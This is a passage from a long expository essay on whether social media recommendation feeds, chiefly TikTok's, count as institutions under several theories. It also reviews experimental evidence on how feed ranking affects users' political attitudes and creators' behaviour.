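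A newer simulation points to a larger role for ranking. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users reacting to real posts from X. The researchers, some of them from Meta, compared three ways of getting users to engage with verified news: adding more of it, moving it up the feed and attaching a celebrity's name. Moving it up worked best. The effect of adding news was similar to the effect in an experiment with real people, but the researchers did not check the effect of position in this way.

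### Mirrors, markets and the freedom to leave

The sceptics' argument also applies beyond extremism. A feed learns from what viewers choose, so they see less of a subject if they swipe past it. TikTok's staff can put a dull video in millions of feeds, but they cannot make anyone finish it. Nobody punishes viewers for ignoring a recommendation, and they can delete the app. On this view, a feed is more like a shop that restocks whatever sells than a government.

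Comparing a feed to a mirror assumes that people want what they watch. TikTok's advice, which Kaplan and colleagues quote, is that the best way to curate the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". But people can watch something without wanting more of it, as drivers do when they slow down to look at a crash. A sceptic can fairly reply that what people say they want is no better a guide, since plenty of people ask for documentaries and watch comedies. Even so, a feed can follow what people want only after somebody has decided which behaviour counts as wanting. In the invented example of the kitchen accident and the Roman roads, the ranking weights determined which video the viewer "wanted".

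The feed may also help form the tastes it follows. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes this mathematically for an app like TikTok. How long a user watches a video affects both the next recommendation and the user's opinion, which then affects how long the user watches the next video. Anyone who measured the opinion halfway through would mistake it for an independent preference. The model assumes that the feed influences opinion, so it cannot prove that this happens. Sceptics can add that all tastes come from somewhere, such as parents, schools or television, but this compares feeds to things that most people call institutions.

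Even if the sceptics are right about YouTube, their evidence may not carry over to TikTok. Chen and colleagues could recognise demand because people had subscribed to channels or followed links to them, but most videos in a TikTok feed come from creators the viewer does not follow. YouTube viewers also usually pick from a page of options, whereas TikTok starts playing a video and viewers decide whether to skip it. The experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues would be hard to repeat in the For You feed because it compared recommendations with a path that the person had at least partly chosen, and a TikTok user who only scrolls has no such path.

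The sceptics' best reason for refusing to compare companies with governments is that users are free to leave. The clearest evidence on this freedom comes from Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, which lost its hosting after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Budak and colleagues report that overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably change, because people moved to similar sites. This suggests that demand did not depend on one company. The case is weaker evidence about people who would like to leave a service that is still running.

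Some people may stay on an app because others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that American college students, on average, wanted payment to give up TikTok alone but would have paid to have other students at their university give it up along with them. A student in that position is free to leave, but her staying does not show that she is glad the app exists.

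Moving to a rival is easier because its feed can learn a newcomer's tastes quickly, as TikTok's did in the cooking experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. But Instagram's Reels and YouTube's Shorts also choose videos by predicting what will hold a viewer's attention, so someone who moves there changes the company in charge but not the way videos are chosen. The freedom to leave limits what a company can do to its users, but it does not settle whether the feed is an institution, since employment and the church are institutions even though employees can resign and churchgoers can stop attending.

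## Does a feed meet the definitions of an institution?

Three parts of TikTok affect how people behave there. The company publishes guidelines on what people may post. Creators share practices, such as putting a video's most gripping moment first. The ranking model, meaning the software's predictions together with the ranking weights, orders the videos. The guidelines meet all four definitions of an institution, those of North, March and Olsen, Scott, and Searle. The ranking model has the weakest claim to being an institution.

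| Definition | Published guidelines | Creators' shared practices | Ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game (North) | Yes | Yes, if creators hold one another to them | Doubtful, because people cannot learn its rules |
| Enduring practices (March and Olsen) | Yes | Yes for lasting ones, no for passing trends | Yes for the method, no for particular weights |
| Three supports (Scott) | Yes, mainly the regulative one | Yes, if creators expect them of one another | Partly |
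| Collective recognition (Searle) | Yes | Rarely | No |

The claim that a feed is an institution makes more sense if "feed" means the system that produces each person's stream of videos. The stream itself is not a good candidate. In *On defining institutions*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) points out that markets may be institutions but market prices are not. One person's stream on one evening is a result, like the price of wheat on one day.

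### Rules that change and that people cannot know

The ranking model constrains creators, since a video with a low score reaches few people, and constraint is central to North's definition. But North also thought that institutions reduce uncertainty. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2014) quotes him as writing that people who want to buy oranges or borrow money know how to do it, "or can learn easily". A creator can read TikTok's guideline on threats before she posts, but the ranking is a source of uncertainty for her because she can't look up how much weight it gives to viewing time, and the company could change that weight tomorrow.

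Nobody outside TikTok can look up the feed's weights. Most people haven't read the tax code either, and taxation is plainly an institution, but a taxpayer can hire an accountant who has read it. The secrecy of the weights is also a problem under Hodgson's definition of institutions as systems of rules, because he defines a rule as something that people have learned and mutually understand. It must also be one that a community uses or could use, so an official's declaration is not enough.

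Creators have working beliefs about the ranking, which researchers call folk theories, and a folk theory can pass Hodgson's test even if it is false. If creators all believed that TikTok penalized videos longer than a minute, they might keep their videos short and advise newcomers to do the same. A rule would then exist among creators, even if the ranking model contained no such penalty.

Frequent change is less of an obstacle than secrecy. Governments adjust tax rates and thresholds almost every year, and two neighbours may owe very different amounts, but income tax itself persists. The March and Olsen definition that Almeida quotes requires only relative stability. TikTok's engineers described a method using a weighted sum of predicted responses in 2021, and the company was still describing that method in 2023. A particular weight may last less than a month, which is too short to meet the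 definition.

Whether a new ranking weight changes the institution or is only an event within it depends on one's theory. Kenneth Shepsle's *The Rules of the Game* (2016) contrasts two views. Douglass North takes the rules as given and asks how people act within them, so new weights start a new game. The alternative treats the rules as part of a wider equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. The company is then a player too, and it might change a weight because creators have learned to exploit the old one. This view suits a ranking that changes often, but it locates the institution in the lasting relationship between company, creators and viewers, of which the ranking model is only one part.

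### Supports and statuses

TikTok's guidelines have regulative support in Scott's sense, because the company writes the rules, checks uploads and removes videos. They also have some normative support, since they prohibit things most people already think are wrong, such as threats. The ranking model monitors people far more closely than any moderator could, but it does not compare their conduct with a standard they are supposed to meet.

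A feed's best claim to being an institution is that it has cultural-cognitive support, meaning shared understandings. Many people now open an app expecting it to choose the next video for them, and Instagram and YouTube have built services on the same expectation. But this expectation supports the practice of watching ranked video rather than any particular feed, and it would survive if TikTok replaced its model entirely. In *Hic sunt leones*, the philosophers Lavinia Marin and Constantin Vică (2024) doubt that current institutions on social media can create common meanings at all, because people there come from many communities that use language differently. They hope that users could build smaller institutions of their own if companies redesigned their algorithms and interfaces. If they are right, shared understandings will be weak across a service with a billion users and stronger within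 a group such as people who film recipes.

It is harder to tell from outside whether creators' practices have normative support. Cutting slow openings is only a habit until creators expect it of one another. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) argue in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a stable norm also needs reinforcement across many interactions.

Searle's definition is the most demanding. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) contrasts money, which works only because people recognise it as money, with a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure. TikTok's guidelines are more like money. When a moderator classes a video as a threat, it counts as a violation, so the company may remove it and the creator may appeal. The ranking model works like the knife because, as Kőszeghy argued, its categories don't need recognition. A low score doesn't take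 away any right, because the creator never had a right to an audience.

### A grammar of rules, norms and strategies

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed a more exact way to tell rules from other regularities in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). Ostrom later won the Nobel prize in economics for her research on how communities manage shared resources such as forests and fisheries. The grammar breaks a statement into as many as five parts:

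- who it applies to
- whether they must, must not or may do something
- what they do
- when and where
- what happens to them otherwise (the "or else")

A statement with all five parts is a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without "must", "must not" or "may" as well, it is a shared strategy. *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, in which Ostrom (2005) and Crawford revised the grammar, gives everyday examples. Villagers who must keep their animals off the irrigation channels or pay a fine are under a rule. A sign telling people to clean the office microwave expresses a norm. Callers who ring back when a phone call drops are following a shared strategy. The grammar is not limited to laws, and *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for analysing such statements, includes private, informal and unwritten arrangements.

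"Users must not post threats, or TikTok will remove the video" is a rule. It forbids all users to post threats and gives removal as the consequence. Because it doesn't mention a time or place, under the institutional grammar it applies at all times and everywhere on the service.

"Creators put the most gripping moment first" is a shared strategy. It specifies who acts and what they do, but nobody has to do it and nobody has announced a consequence for not doing it. A creator follows it because she thinks it works. If creators came to think that a video must open this way, the strategy would become a norm. An agency that managed creators could write the requirement into its contracts, with dismissal as the penalty. It would then be a rule for the agency's clients, but still a norm or a strategy for everyone else.

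Crawford and Ostrom also suggest how to detect a "must". Their formal models add the effects of a shared sense of obligation to the material payoffs. Someone who breaks a norm may feel guilty or lose standing, and someone who keeps it may feel proud or improve their reputation. A norm is therefore easiest to see when people follow it against their material interests. If TikTok stopped rewarding gripping openings and creators kept using them because they thought slow ones were unprofessional, they would be following a norm. If they dropped the format within a month, they had probably only been using it as a strategy.

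### Whether losing reach is a penalty

"A Grammar of Institutions" sets three conditions for a consequence to count as an "or else". People must have decided on it collectively, in a body with authority over the matter. Another rule or norm must permit or oblige somebody to impose it, usually by lifting a ban that would otherwise apply. Somebody must also be responsible for watching for violations. A private organisation's penalties can qualify, because the state need not be involved. A creator whose video opens slowly and gets 300 plays instead of 30,000 may well feel that TikTok has punished her, but the lost plays are an "or else" only if they meet these conditions.

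Removing videos that contain threats meets these conditions. The company adopted the penalty as policy, although users had no part in the decision. Moderators and automated tools check uploads, and moderators, unlike ordinary users, may delete other people's videos. Showing a video to fewer people because it opens slowly does not appear to meet the conditions. TikTok's staff gave viewing time a weight, but as far as anyone knows they did not decide that slow openings should have consequences. Nobody needed special permission to show the video to fewer people, and the software recorded whether viewers kept watching, not whether the creator had obeyed a rule.

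Ostrom and Crawford discuss a similar case from game theory, in which each player cooperates because the others will otherwise stop cooperating for good. They classify this as a shared strategy rather than a rule, because the players have no duty to cooperate and the threat is only what self-interested people would do anyway. Viewers who swipe away from a slow video are also pursuing their own interests. So losing reach does not count as an "or else", the penalty for breaking a rule, when nobody has imposed a duty.

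The harder case is a video that TikTok leaves on the service but keeps out of the For You feed because it doesn't suit a broad audience. The creator broke no ban by posting it, but the company has written a standard, and its tools and staff apply it. The grammar can treat this as permission with a condition. If a forestry agency lets people cut trees with a permit, it forbids cutting without one. Similarly, if only videos that suit a broad audience may enter the feed, other videos may not. A creator's plays can therefore drop because of a rule or because viewers lost interest, and she may not be able to tell which.

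Under the grammar, the weights themselves do not seem to be rules, because "must" makes sense only if the person could do otherwise, and software that multiplies expected seconds by a weight cannot disobey. A manager's instruction to an engineer to halve the weight can be a rule, but the weight in the code is not one. The weight fits the last part of Crawford and Ostrom's definition of institutions as lasting regularities in what people do, structured by rules, norms and shared strategies "as well as by the physical world".

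In Ostrom's village, the course of an irrigation channel affects which fields get water and which farmers prosper. People dug the channel, and the powerful ones may have dug it to suit themselves. The channel is still not a rule, but the fine for letting animals trample it is. On this reading, the ranking model distributes attention as the channel distributes water, and the rules are the ones people make about the model.

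Scholars who regard algorithms as institutions could reply that the weights express a policy, which a ditch does not. If the villagers agree that each field gets two hours of water a day and install an automatic gate to deliver it, the agreement is a rule even though a machine carries it out. But the villagers know what they agreed, so if a field gets only one hour they can say that the gate is wrong. Creators can't check the ranking this way when the weights are secret. If TikTok published its weights and promised to keep to them, there would be a much stronger case for calling the ranking a rule.

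### When creators copy one another

Hindriks and Guala argue that an institution is a rule in equilibrium, meaning that people follow it because it is in their interest to do so as long as others do, so a written rule alone is not enough. On many American highways with a 65 mph limit, drivers go up to 75 and the police mostly leave them alone, which makes the real limit about 75. Hindriks's later paper *Institutions and their strength* calls an institution weak when conduct departs from its official standard. By that measure, TikTok's guidelines are a weaker institution wherever moderators leave up many videos that break them.

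A regular pattern of behaviour is not enough either. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight, and the one that arrives first nearly always keeps the patch after a short fight. The pattern is an equilibrium, but Hindriks and Guala do not count it as an institution because butterflies, unlike humans, cannot represent the rule to themselves or invent a different one. Besides the pattern, a rule in equilibrium requires that people can put the rule into words or symbols and that each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

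An invented example shows when creators' copying meets the second requirement. Ana and Ben make similar videos, and each chooses between a gripping opening and a slow one. The table shows how many thousand plays each of them gets, with Ana's figure first, under two assumptions about the audience.

| Ana's opening | Ben's opening | If viewers form habits | If creators race for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
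| Gripping | Gripping | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Gripping | Slow | 2, 1 | 7, 1 |
| Slow | Gripping | 1, 2 | 1, 7 |
| Slow | Slow | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

Viewers who form habits get used to the opening they usually see, and a mixture leaves them unsure whether to wait. When Ben uses a gripping opening, Ana gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 1 by opening slowly. When Ben opens slowly, she gets 3 by opening slowly and 2 with a gripping opening. Ben's payoffs follow the same pattern. Each creator does best by copying the other, so two gripping openings are an equilibrium, and so are two slow ones. If both use gripping openings and also have advice for doing so, such as "start with the best bit", they have a rule in equilibrium.

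If creators race for attention, a gripping opening draws viewers away from a slow one. Ana then does better with a gripping opening whatever Ben does. She gets 4 instead of 1 if his is gripping, and 7 instead of 5 if his is slow. The same is true for Ben, so both choose gripping openings and get 4 each, though they would get 5 each if both chose slow ones. Hindriks and Guala deny that the outcome of such a prisoner's dilemma is an institution, because neither player has any reason to coordinate with the other, or even to think about what the other will do.

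An outsider would see two gripping openings with 4,000 plays each under both assumptions, so counting formats can't show whether creators have an institution. It would help to observe what happens when some creators change their format while the ranking stays the same. Ana should follow Ben back to slow openings if viewers' habits matter, but not if she is in a race. Some apparent copying may also be closer to the butterflies. For example, if creators with slow openings get discouraged and quit while the others carry on as before, the share of gripping openings will rise although nobody has followed a rule.

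The theory also suggests that the feed could serve as a signal. People who want to coordinate often need a signal that all of them can see, such as the traffic light in Hindriks and Guala's example. A newcomer to TikTok can scroll through the feed to find out which formats are popular and choose accordingly. The feed would then resemble the light, and the institution would be the rule that creators follow when they see the signal. The feed could still be a signal even though it changes often, since traffic lights do too. Personalisation is more of a problem, because a traffic light works only if the drivers on both roads can rely on signals that match. Ana and Ben see different feeds and may draw different conclusions about what is popular. Public play counts should coordinate creators better because they are the same for everyone.

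Hodgson objects to including equilibrium in the definition at all. He compares it to defining a bird as an animal that is flying, which would exclude a bird on a branch. The objection matters for feeds because their rankings keep changing. If a new ranking weight confused creators for a few weeks before they returned to their old format, Hindriks and Guala's account would imply that the institution had lapsed and then come back. Hodgson could say that it lasted throughout, because creators still understood the rule and could follow it again.

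### Disputes that are only about the word

Hindriks and Guala treat driving on the right as an institution, but Searle does not, because the rule doesn't create the kinds of rights and obligations that property or marriage does. They don't disagree about any facts of American traffic, and Searle writes that it doesn't matter whether we use the word "institution" as long as we see how the rules of property differ from a rule of the road.

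Much of the argument about whether feeds are institutions is about how to define the word. Hodgson counts organisations as institutions because they contain systems of rules, so for him ByteDance is an institution. By the definitions in North's book, ByteDance would be an organisation rather than an institution, although North later agreed in correspondence with Hodgson that organisations can be treated as a special kind of institution. The choice between these definitions doesn't change any facts about the company. Similarly, two people who call the ranking model an institution and machinery within an institution, respectively, disagree about little of substance if they both accept that staff choose the weights, that the results affect many people and that outsiders can't read the rules.

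Other disagreements are about facts and would remain even if people changed the terms they used. People can disagree about whether creators feel obliged to follow a format or only find it useful, and about how long a practice would continue after the ranking weights that encouraged it were changed. They can also disagree about whether a video lost reach because staff applied a standard or because viewers were bored. The answers affect what a creator could reasonably complain about.

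The democratic control that Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida want doesn't depend on calling a feed an institution either. Whether or not an irrigation channel is an institution, farmers can demand a say in where it runs if they show that it affects their harvests and that somebody decides its course.

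## Do feeds change what viewers do and believe?

Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a feed over the same period, so they randomly divide people into groups, change the feed for one group and compare the groups afterwards. In a large sample, random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, including the tastes that were hard to separate from recommendations in the YouTube studies.

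Most of these experiments concern American politics, and most took place on Facebook and X. People generally use a service more when it ranks the posts they see than when it shows the newest first. Whether ranking also changes what they believe is much less clear.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with university researchers on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some volunteers. Columbia Journalism Review puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December.

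People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both services and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less abuse and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

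*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion trial in which researchers reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Another team removed reshared posts. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. These results are evidence against the popular idea that people would become less hostile if they saw fewer voices they agreed with, at least over a few months.

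Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a serious criticism of the chronological trial in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had altered the ranked feed while the trial was running. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to make unreliable news less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The comparison group, which kept the ranked feed, was therefore not seeing Facebook's usual ranking.

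Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of Meta's emergency changes. Much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from measures Meta later withdrew. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and studied periods that only partly overlap.

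This matters most for the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, although a comparison with the usual ranking might have given a different result. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could improve its ranking while researchers are studying it, since platforms do not have to announce such changes, but they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

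A further trial from the same project appeared in July 2026. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, assesses it in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to such sources fell by about 70% in that half, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each service changed, including belief in false claims and trust in the media.

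The trial changed feeds only slightly. On Facebook it removed about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day. The sources it targeted supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but roughly 60% of the political and social posts that the most exposed 2.5% saw from pages and groups. The heaviest consumers did not change their views either, though the estimates for them are less precise. Rizoiu also objects that the trial counted only sources that fact-checkers had flagged. By one estimate, misleading posts about COVID vaccines that nobody had flagged had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers did flag.

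### Changing how much hostility people see

Sorting posts by date mixes calm posts with angry ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later wanted to change the amount of hostile content directly, without a company's permission, so they wrote a browser extension that reordered a person's X feed before it reached the screen. The final version of their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

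A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and labelled the post hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw. The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers did not change anyone's feed for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the treated group's feeds.

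People then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American attitudes took about three years to shift by as much. Both effect estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension hid hostile posts, but the survey after the trial found no lasting difference in emotions.

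About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the team admitted only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics. It also surveyed them the day after the trial ended, so it could not tell whether the warmer feelings lasted a month.

A longer trial found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. One ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher and ranked insults and outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

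Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences online. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed did not always reduce use.

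These figures come from a minority of the 17,095 people who installed the extension. Just over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the team received only 3,739 responses to the last survey. As far as the researchers could tell, the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants who opened the same services on their phones saw the ordinary feed.

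Ranking by engagement may show people more hostility than they would choose. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users about posts the ranking picked for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts and attacks on political opponents, which made readers feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Reranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced hostility but may have favoured posts that matched their existing views. The study measured immediate reactions, so it is better evidence of what people want from a feed than of how a feed changes their opinions.

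### Turning the ranking on and off

The Meta trial turned off ranking for people who were used to a ranked feed. If the ranking had already changed their opinions or habits, those changes could have persisted, and the trial would have found no effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one.

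In the summer of 2023, months after Musk bought Twitter, researchers recruited active American users of the platform through the survey firm YouGov. About three-quarters were already using the default ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. This created two experiments among the 4,965 people who finished, one that turned ranking on for some of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed and another that turned it off for some of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed.

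| At the end of the trial | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
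| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the ranking on moved opinion in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off did not move opinion back, with an estimated effect close to zero. Neither change had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation, in line with the Meta trial. People may change their minds about a war or a court case more readily than about which party they belong to.

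A likely explanation is the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning off the ranking does not remove them. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

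If this is right, a company can influence people through a ranking it no longer uses, and experiments that only turn the ranking off will miss that influence. It may also explain why an earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook reduced polarisation, when switching to a chronological feed did not, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Lasting influence makes it harder to dismiss the feed as a display that people can simply walk past, like a supermarket's sweets, because such a display mostly stops working when the shop takes it down. It does not make the ranking an institution, since a good advertisement can also win customers for years.

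The evidence for lasting influence is still indirect because the researchers compared two groups that had chosen different feeds before the trial began. The clearest test, which they did not run, would have been to turn the ranking on for some users and then off again. The chronological users were slightly older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they see. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. The study also covered only one service in one summer, a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

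The same mechanism may be weaker on TikTok, where people see few videos from creators they follow. But their viewing history persists, which may help explain why skipped topics often returned in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

### What is known about TikTok

TikTok's ranking has more opportunity to influence viewers than Facebook's or X's, but the evidence about it is the thinnest. No independent team appears to have randomly changed the For You feeds of real users and then measured what they believed. Browser extensions cannot reorder a feed in a phone app. The experiment described earlier that hid videos from 68 people measured their satisfaction with the feed, not their opinions. TikTok has run large trials of its own, including the one that withheld a safeguard from some American users, but it did not publish the results.

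Researchers have instead studied the two parts of the question separately. Some use automated accounts to find out what TikTok shows people, and others show people TikTok videos to find out how they respond.

In the largest political audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created new accounts every week for 27 weeks, with simulated locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Accounts assigned a party watched up to 400 videos favourable to it on the first day. For the next six days they watched whatever the For You feed supplied, without liking or following anything. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side than the Republican accounts, most of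 it attacks on Democrats.

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tests whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. The team simulated 48 feeds in which a video's chance of appearing depended on likes, comments, plays, followers or similar measures. None reproduced the skew, and most leaned towards the Democrats. The team also calculated that if some hidden measure of engagement explained the result, the gap between the parties' videos on that measure would have to be 98 times the gap in likes.

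The multiple is less decisive than it sounds because it depends on how small the gap in likes was. Outsiders also cannot see how long TikTok expects people to watch each video. If the system learned that Republican videos held viewers for longer, it would show more of them, even if nobody at TikTok had decided to favour a party. The team started 567 runs, of which 323 met its criteria after TikTok blocked some accounts and others lost their connection. It could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations, but found no significant partisan difference between these and a large sample of the rest. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the team's earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew, so its method does not always find a Republican lean.

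An audit of this kind measures what a feed offers, not how it affects people's votes or opinions. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), which looks at depression, has the same limit. Its researchers ran 30 accounts for a week in January 2026, some of which searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and others for help with depression. They could compare the videos that followed, but they could not measure the videos' effect on mood because the accounts were automated.

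Experiments suggest that short videos can change people's minds, at least briefly. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a replica of the TikTok app and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos by influencers who praise China, some contained Chinese state media, and others contained neither. Most participants could skip videos as they would on TikTok.

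The influencers' videos made people more favourable towards China, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched. State media made them less favourable, by about 0.05 points a minute. The most persuasive videos tended to show modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure, while the state media videos that hurt China's image most criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. Neither kind changed how many people clicked to sign a petition about the Tiananmen massacre. The researchers measured attitudes straight after viewing, so they could not say how long the effect lasted. They also chose the videos themselves, and found that even pro-China influencers appeared relatively rarely on the real TikTok.

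Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, found that watching political influencers increased negative emotions among students at a large American public university but had no apparent effect on their political attitudes. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube, slanted its recommendations towards one side, and let people choose what to watch. Even strong slants had little effect on opinions about policy.

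The subject may explain the difference, because many Americans have probably thought less about Chinese infrastructure than about disputes at home. The design may also explain it, since Liu and colleagues changed the options on offer, while Incerti and colleagues put the videos straight into the feed. TikTok's feed is more like the second design. Still, concluding that a Republican lean in the 2024 recommendations changed anyone's vote would require several assumptions, and no published experiment has tested the whole sequence from recommendations to votes.

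### What an experiment on individuals can miss

All of these experiments change some people's feeds and leave everyone else's the same. This method works less well for feeds than for headache pills, because people in both groups watch the same creators and talk to one another, so changing one group's feeds can also affect the other group.

Experiments that give some users a chronological feed can miss most of the effect of ranking, because ranking also changes what creators post, and that change reaches users on either feed. Suppose that creators on a service without ranking would make 10 hostile posts in every 100. Once the service ranks by engagement, they learn that hostile posts get more engagement and make 20. The ranking also moves hostile posts up, so people see 24 in every 100. A researcher now gives a random group a chronological feed. This group sees 20 hostile posts and the control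 group sees 24, so the experiment finds a difference of 4. The full effect is 14, because without ranking everyone would have seen only 10.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a trial in which a video platform assigned 10% of its registered users to a feed that boosted celebrities' reminder videos late at night. For 200,000 users, the researchers could compare what the feed recommended with what people played. A sample that large let them detect very small differences between the groups, but it could not show how creators would respond if the platform boosted such videos for everyone.

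Viewers can also affect each other directly. If a woman in the treated group becomes angrier and quarrels with her brother in the control group, he may get angrier too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The difference would also shrink if a feed persuaded most people that everybody despises the other party, and those who never saw the posts picked up the idea at work.

Stray and colleagues expect the reduction in polarisation they found to be larger if a company changed the ranking for everyone, because less polarised people share less polarising posts and creators would have a reason to adapt. But Incerti and colleagues warn that the influencers in their study might persuade less if everyone saw a great deal of their work. More exposure might, for example, provoke replies from critics of China, and four minutes on a replica app is too short for that to happen.

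An experiment could miss a collective effect, but that possibility is not evidence that the effect exists, and anyone who uses it to dismiss every null result is no longer testing the claim. Researchers can look for collective effects by comparing whole communities. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, does this by using the staggered arrival of Facebook at American colleges. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook reached their campus, compared with that of students at colleges that did not yet have it. This design counts the effect on students who never joined, but Facebook was then very different from TikTok and did not yet have a ranked feed.

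TikTok's separation of its American service could allow a similar comparison. If the venture's retrained models start to recommend different videos from ByteDance's, researchers could track opinions and habits in the United States and in a country that kept the global service, such as Canada. But they would be comparing only two countries, so an election, a recession or a change in the news in one of them could also cause any difference they found.

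## Do feeds set norms for creators and organisations?

Creators have more reason than viewers to study a feed, because their audience and often their income depend on it. So do the newspapers, record labels and political parties that compete with them for views. If a feed sets norms for anyone, it probably does so for the people and organisations that supply its content.

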